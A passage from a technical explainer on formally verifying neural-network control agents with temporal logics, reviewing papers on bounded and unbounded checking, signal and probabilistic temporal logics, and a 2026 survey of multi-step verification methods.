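Hosseini and colleagues describe both methods for one inequality at one step and argue that this is enough, since bounded formulas are combinations of such inequalities. But checking the inequalities separately does not work for "or". From a level of 0.8, the tank's next level is 0.8 or 1.3, so every path satisfies "above 1 or below 1 at the next step", even though neither half holds on every path. The solver has to look for one path that violates both halves. A single MILP can express this, so bounded checking remains decidable.

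The speed test used a network with two recurrent layers of 32 nodes, trained to land a simulated spacecraft in wind, and checked whether the spacecraft's tilt stays within a limit at a given step. At step 5, the new method took 50 to 56 seconds, while RNSVerify, a 2019 tool that unrolls a recurrent network into a much larger feed-forward one, took over two hours. At step 10, the new method took 396 to 553 seconds, while recursive MILP alone, which Hosseini and Lomuscio had published in 2023, took 1,392 to 2,241 seconds. The new method was therefore about 3.5 to 4 times faster than recursive MILP at step 10, less than the order of magnitude that the paper claims for longer runs.

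### Which unbounded properties they settled

The unbounded tests used single agents. In Cart Pole, a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The specification requires that the pole's angle always stay within a limit and that the cart always stay within 1 unit of the centre. Hosseini and colleagues tried three networks and four angle limits, from 4.5 to 18 degrees.

- A network with one layer of 16 nodes failed at every limit, and the program found each violation in under 3 seconds.
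- A network with two layers of 16 nodes passed at every limit, and each proof took 5 to 12 seconds.
- A network with one layer of 32 nodes passed at 4.5 degrees, with a proof that took 41 seconds.

A pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within every wider limit, so the last proof covers all four limits. Yet the program timed out after 10,000 seconds at 6 and 18 degrees and ran for 7,571 seconds at 9. These results are odd because the proof came from the search that starts from the initial states, which finds an invariant that does not depend on the limit.

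In three of the proofs for the two-layer network, the search from all states succeeded at depth 1, which means that every state in the model meets the requirement after at most one step. But the stated cart positions run from −4.8 to 4.8, and a stationary cart 4 units from the centre would still be far outside the limit of 1 a step later. The checks may have used a narrower range of states, in which case the guarantee holds only if the system cannot leave that range.

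The "eventually" test used a pendulum that the agent has to swing up to a given height. The searches took 32 to 183 seconds for a network with 10 nodes and 2,156 to 6,903 seconds for one with 20. For a two-layer network, the search took 8,626 seconds at the lowest height and timed out at the other three. Hosseini and colleagues report that the smallest network performed worst. Bound propagation alone settled none of these cases.

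The experiments with two and four agents covered only bounded formulas, for up to nine steps, and checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The agents move around a plane with landmarks. One formula requires the first agent to reach a landmark and stay there, and the other requires it to keep coming back to one. The printed results show the agent staying at a landmark but not coming back to one, which is impossible because an agent that stays also meets the second requirement. The two formulas are probably swapped, which would mean the agent keeps returning but does not always stay.

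### What a move to LTL gives up

These methods do not cover recoverability properties such as AG EF home, which have no LTL equivalent. For the tank, one such property is AG EF full, where "full" means a level above 1.2.

An invariant and a bounded CTL check can together prove AG EF full. We take the invariant, the levels from 0 to 1.5, as a new set of initial states and check EF³ full. From a level of 0, three steps of rain bring the water to 1.5, and no other level needs more than three. The system never leaves the invariant, and every state in it can reach "full" within three steps, so AG EF full holds without a step limit.

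This combination needs one step limit that works for the whole invariant, and there may not be one, as in the example of the doubling level.

### Margins, probabilities and strategies

CTL and LTL formulas are either true or false, and neither language measures how close a system comes to a violation or how likely one is. Other temporal logics address such questions:

| Language | Question it can answer about the tank |
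|---|---|
| Signal temporal logic | How close does this run come to overflowing? |
| Probabilistic CTL | How likely is the level to exceed 1.4 metres? |
| Timed strategic logics | Can the agent prevent an overflow until a deadline, whatever the environment does? |

*Signal temporal logic* describes real-valued quantities that change over continuous time. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) explains that the logic can give a formula a number, called its *robustness*, as well as a truth value. The robustness of an inequality is the quantity's distance from the threshold, negative if the inequality is false. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over the period and "eventually" the largest.

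In the aircraft counterexample, the relative altitude $h$ at four successive whole seconds is −129, −110.5, −100.1 and −97.7 feet. Safety means $h > 100$ or $h < -100$, which has robustness $|h| - 100$. The robustness values are therefore 29, 10.5, 0.1 and −2.3 feet, and the robustness of "always safe" is the lowest of these, −2.3 feet. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes robustness as roughly how far a signal can shift before the verdict changes. Here, if the other aircraft were 2.3 feet lower throughout, the run would just pass. One second before the violation, the run met the safety condition by only 0.1 feet.

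Robustness is defined for a single run. To cover a set of runs, *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2021) takes the worst value in the set. In the tank example, the worst robustness of "always below 1.6" is 0.1, because the level can reach 1.5 but no higher. A positive worst case over all runs proves the requirement, but finding that worst case is as hard as verification. Robustness values also depend on units. If a formula combines an altitude in feet with a time in seconds, its robustness is the smaller of two quantities that can't be meaningfully compared.

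*Probabilistic CTL* replaces A and E with a condition on probability, so a formula can require a response within two seconds with a probability of at least 98%. Suppose the tank has a 10% chance of rain at each step, independently of the other steps, and the level starts at 0. The level exceeds 1.4 within three steps only if it rains at all three, which has a probability of 0.001. With no step limit, enough rain eventually falls to exceed 1.4 with probability 1. Ordinary CTL cannot distinguish these cases from others in which an overflow is possible but not certain. Probabilistic CTL requires a model with the right probabilities, which an engineer may not have.

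*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) applies probabilistic CTL to games in which trained neural agents take turns. Its program combines the agents into one joint agent and records in each state whose turn it is. In each state it reaches, it runs the network of the agent whose turn it is and adds only the states that the chosen action can lead to, until it finds no new ones. The resulting model branches only on chance events, and a standard probabilistic model checker can analyse it. This avoids translating the networks into constraints, but the game must have finitely many states.

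In one game, three agents collect coins on a four-by-four grid. The model had 199 states, and the check took 47 seconds and found a collision probability of 0.36. In a simplified Pokémon battle that was close to ending, the first agent used its last healing item with a probability of 0.65. That check needed 6,720 states, whereas a model of every possible choice had over 31 million states and ran out of memory. The check of a complete battle did not finish within 24 hours.

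Gross also reports handling over 100 agents in a simple gambling game, compared with 23 for a model that includes every choice. The comparison favours the new method because its model covers only what the trained agents do, while the other covers anything they could do. The trained agents also left few states to explore, with only 100 in the 100-agent model. The method always takes a network's most probable action, so the result may not hold for a deployed agent that chooses its actions at random.

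*Timed strategic logics* combine deadlines in continuous time with the coalitions of alternating-time temporal logic. Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistic Strategic Timed CTL*, add probabilities as well. Their example is a controller that decides which of several trains may enter a tunnel. The specification is

$$\langle\!\langle C \rangle\!\rangle\,\mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.8}\,\mathrm{F}_{[0,T]}(\mathrm{passed}_1 \land \mathrm{passed}_2),$$

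which means that the controller $C$ has a strategy that gets trains 1 and 2 through by time $T$ with a probability of at least 0.8.

The controller has no memory and sees only its own local state, so a strategy that always makes the same choice in the initial state keeps selecting the same train and cannot succeed. A strategy that chooses at random can select one train the first time and the other later. Because strategies depend only on local states, a true formula describes something the controller could do, unlike in the bounded logic that Akintunde and colleagues used for two aircraft.

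The model checker PRISM searched for suitable probabilities. With $T = 100$, it took 0.1 seconds for two trains, 29 seconds for three and 493 seconds for four. It ran out of memory with five trains and returned no probabilities for more than five. None of the agents contained a neural network.

### How far multi-step verification scales

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes methods that check one decision from those that check a whole run. Most of the tools it lists check a single decision, such as whether a network can choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. These tools are the most mature and scale best, but they can miss small errors that add up over time. Only three entries in the survey's table cover several steps, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees.

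Marzari and colleagues identify scale as the main obstacle for multi-step methods. Approximate methods compute a set that contains all the reachable states, but this set tends to become less precise with every step. Splitting it into smaller parts restores precision but requires more computation. They also find no standard benchmarks for multi-step methods. Even the shared problems in the annual competition, such as VerticalCAS, come in different versions for different tools.

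A *certificate* is a function that proves a property of every step of a run at once, which avoids following the run step by step. A *barrier function* is a certificate that is negative on the unsafe states and non-negative on a set that the system never leaves, so it defines an invariant. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training a neural network on sample runs to serve as a certificate. A solver then checks the network against the full model, so the proof does not depend on the samples being representative. But Marzari and colleagues point out that verifying the network becomes harder as it grows.

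Most methods also assume that the environment's behaviour is known or closely approximated. Engineers may know the behaviour of a deployed robot's environment only roughly, and it may change over time. Recurrent networks add a further difficulty, because simple bounds on an agent's memory can include values that no actual history produces. Verification may then raise a false alarm or give no answer.

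Checking each agent separately is not always enough to ensure that the whole group is safe. For example, either of the two robots in the corridor can go north alone without harm, but they block the way if both do. Marzari and colleagues leave open when separate checks are enough.

The constraint methods described so far do not cover transformers, the networks behind current language models, because their attention mechanism is not piecewise-linear and their input can be a history of varying length. Marzari and colleagues list verifying transformer-based agents as an open problem.
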